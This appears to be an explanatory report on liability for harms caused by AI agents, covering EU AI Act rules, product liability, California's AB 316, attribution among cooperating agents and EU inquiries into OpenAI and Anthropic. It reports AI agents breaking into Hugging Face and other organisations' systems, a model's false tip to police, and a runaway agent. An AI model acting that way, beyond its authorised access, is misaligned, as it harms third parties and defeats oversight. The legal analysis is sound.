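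The EU postponed these duties, along with other high-risk rules, to December 2, 2027 for listed uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products (Data Protection Report, 2026). They won't apply to most of the agents described so far. The logs generally don't have to name anyone, except in remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where they must identify the people who checked the result.

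Article 73 requires the supplier of a high-risk system to report serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to property or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The supplier must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused or probably caused the incident, and normally no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. Until it has informed the authorities, the supplier may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes.

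The reporting duty is in a different chapter from the rules that the EU postponed. But it covers only high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect until the rules that define those systems apply.

Reporting rules do little about incidents that nobody notices, because the deadline runs from when the company becomes aware. Anthropic took 72 days to discover its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police, then nine more to tell the police. If Article 73 had covered that incident, Anthropic would still have met the 15-day limit.

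### Evidence and presumptions in product liability

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives injured people more help. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and a maker can be liable for a defect even if it wasn't careless. The directive covers products that go on the market or into service after December 9, 2026.

Suppose a household assistant deletes a family's photographs. The family would have to prove that the assistant was defective and that the defect caused the loss. But once they have presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it must protect trade secrets.

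The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- the maker fails to disclose the relevant evidence it has;
- the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

If the family shows a defect and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, the family need only show that it is likely. The maker can rebut all of these presumptions.

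The disclosure rule covers only evidence the maker has, so a company that routinely deleted its logs would probably not face the presumption that applies when a maker fails to disclose. The family might still benefit from the rule on technical complexity.

The directive also gives sellers a reason to help with attribution. If an injured person cannot identify a maker, importer or similar company in the EU, they can ask the seller to name one, or to name its own supplier. A seller that fails to answer within a month can become liable itself.

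But the directive protects only individuals, and only against certain losses, mainly death, injury, damage to non-business property and the loss of non-business data. Neither Hugging Face nor someone who lost only money to a scam could use it. Its presumptions also don't help with a claim that an operator used an agent carelessly, because they apply only to claims about defective products. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have added a presumption of causation for claims based on fault, but the European Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025.

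### California's AB 316

California has instead removed a defence. Its law AB 316, which the lawsuit against OpenAI relies on, prevents a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or blame another party.

The owner of the runaway price-monitoring agent could not defend a lawsuit by saying that the agent acted on its own. The other company would still have to prove that the owner had been careless, for example by setting no limit on the number of queries. If the owner had set a reasonable limit and a bug in someone else's software caused the agent to exceed it, the claim might fail even though everyone agreed whose agent it was.

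Much can remain in dispute even when everyone knows who was involved in an incident. In 2018, an Uber self-driving test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) recount in *Operational Agency* that prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Mukherjee and Chang warn that blame may fall on the nearest human, however little control that person had.

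One proposal is for courts to examine an AI system's behavior for evidence of the choices people made. The goals it pursues would stand in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for the care its makers took. This might help a court compare the developer's conduct with the operator's. The system's behavior is less convincing as evidence of intent, because an agent can pursue a goal that nobody gave it.

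### When several companies' agents cause the harm together

Liability becomes harder to assign when agents from different companies work together. Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* in June 2026, describes a case in which Company X's agent hands a task to Company Y's agent, which calls on Company Z's, and harm results from a combination that no person chose.

Several familiar liability doctrines fit incidents involving AI agents badly. The rules on defective components assume that a manufacturer chose its product's parts, but here an agent chose them while running. An employer's liability for its workers depends on whether someone authorised the work. Courts can hold several wrongdoers liable together, but dividing the blame requires evidence of what each contributed, and companies rarely log the exchanges between their agents.

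Srinivasan objects that AB 316 does not specify which of the three companies loses the defence that the AI acted autonomously. The wording seems to cover all three, since each developed or used one of the agents. The law leaves open how they should share the damages.

The California Supreme Court dealt with similar uncertainty in *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third, and nobody could tell whose shot had hit him in the eye. The court held both liable unless one could prove that the shot wasn't his. The rule might help a victim of X, Y and Z, but the victim would first have to identify all three companies and show that each had been careless.

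A wrongdoer might also divide an act among agents on purpose, which Sardianos and colleagues call "attribution laundering". Courts often ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act, and with enough spare agents it would have happened anyway.

Suppose three agents have orders to send a fraudulent payment, and the second and third will act only if the first fails. The first one sends it. Removing any one agent would not have prevented the fraud, but removing all three would. Sardianos and colleagues measure this with a number they call the synergy residual:

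*ρ* = (*v*(all) − sum of *v*(each)) / *v*(all)

Here *v* is the reduction in the probability of harm when investigators replay the events without an agent or group of agents. In this example *v*(all) is 1 and each agent's own *v* is 0, so *ρ* is 1. A value near 1 is a sign that the agents could replace one another. Suppose instead that one agent finds the victim, another writes the message and a third sends it. Removing any of them would have prevented the fraud, so each has a *v* of 1, and *ρ* is (1 − 3) / 1, or −2.

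To find out which agent actually caused the harm, investigators replay the events without the first agent, keeping the two spare agents inactive, as they were in reality. The payment no longer happens, so the first agent counts as a cause. The paper proposes graded attribution, which reports this result separately from each agent's share of responsibility and from which people were accountable. Accountability depends on who could have foreseen the harm and who could have stopped it.

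The separation matters because the numbers can be misleading. The paper divides responsibility with the Shapley value, a standard method from game theory that averages each member's contribution over every order in which the group could form. This method would give each of the three interchangeable agents a third of the responsibility, even though only one sent the payment. Many companies run spare agents for reliability, which would produce the same high *ρ* as deliberate laundering. Replays may also be impossible if a provider has since changed its model.

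If one fraudster controls all three agents, a court does not need to divide responsibility among them. Laundering is a greater problem when the agents belong to different people, because each person can blame the others.

Srinivasan wants regulators to require a log entry whenever one agent hands work to another, recording the agent, its developer, its instructions and its output. Legislatures should also decide how the companies involved share liability, perhaps by presuming that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. This presumption would give victims an obvious defendant, but it could be unfair to a developer whose customer configured the agent recklessly. A presumption against the operator would be closer to the rules for vehicle owners.

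Article 25 of the EU's AI Act is a partial answer. The amended text, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires a high-risk system's supplier to have written agreements with the companies whose models, tools or services it uses. These agreements must set out what information and technical access those companies will provide. When an agent chooses another company's tool in the middle of a task, its supplier is unlikely to have such an agreement with that company.

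### The European Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

Nobody disputes whose agents broke into Hugging Face, or that Anthropic's Claude got into three other organisations' systems during testing. The question in Brussels is whether either company violated the AI Act.

The Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October 2026. It had found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which draws on Euronews reporting. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Stanciuc reports that the Commission also asked whether the intrusions had affected any EU-based organisations.

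As of December 6, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings, and people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the decision could be delayed until January.

The main obstacle is the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. The exemption seems to fit the OpenAI prototype that carried out most of the intrusion, since the company never intended to release it. It fits GPT-5.6 Sol less well if that model was already on the market.

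The Commission could argue that the companies broke the rules in how they managed risk, rather than through the intrusions. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks from developing a model. Developers must also protect their models against security failures and report serious incidents without undue delay. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The companies could reply that duties for models on the market do not extend to unreleased ones.

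Neither a register entry nor a log search would settle that argument. The Commission needs to know what the companies expected their agents to do, which safeguards they tested and when they learned that those safeguards had failed. Most of that evidence is in the companies' files. Under the Act, the Commission has some leverage because it can fine a company for breaching its duties or for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.
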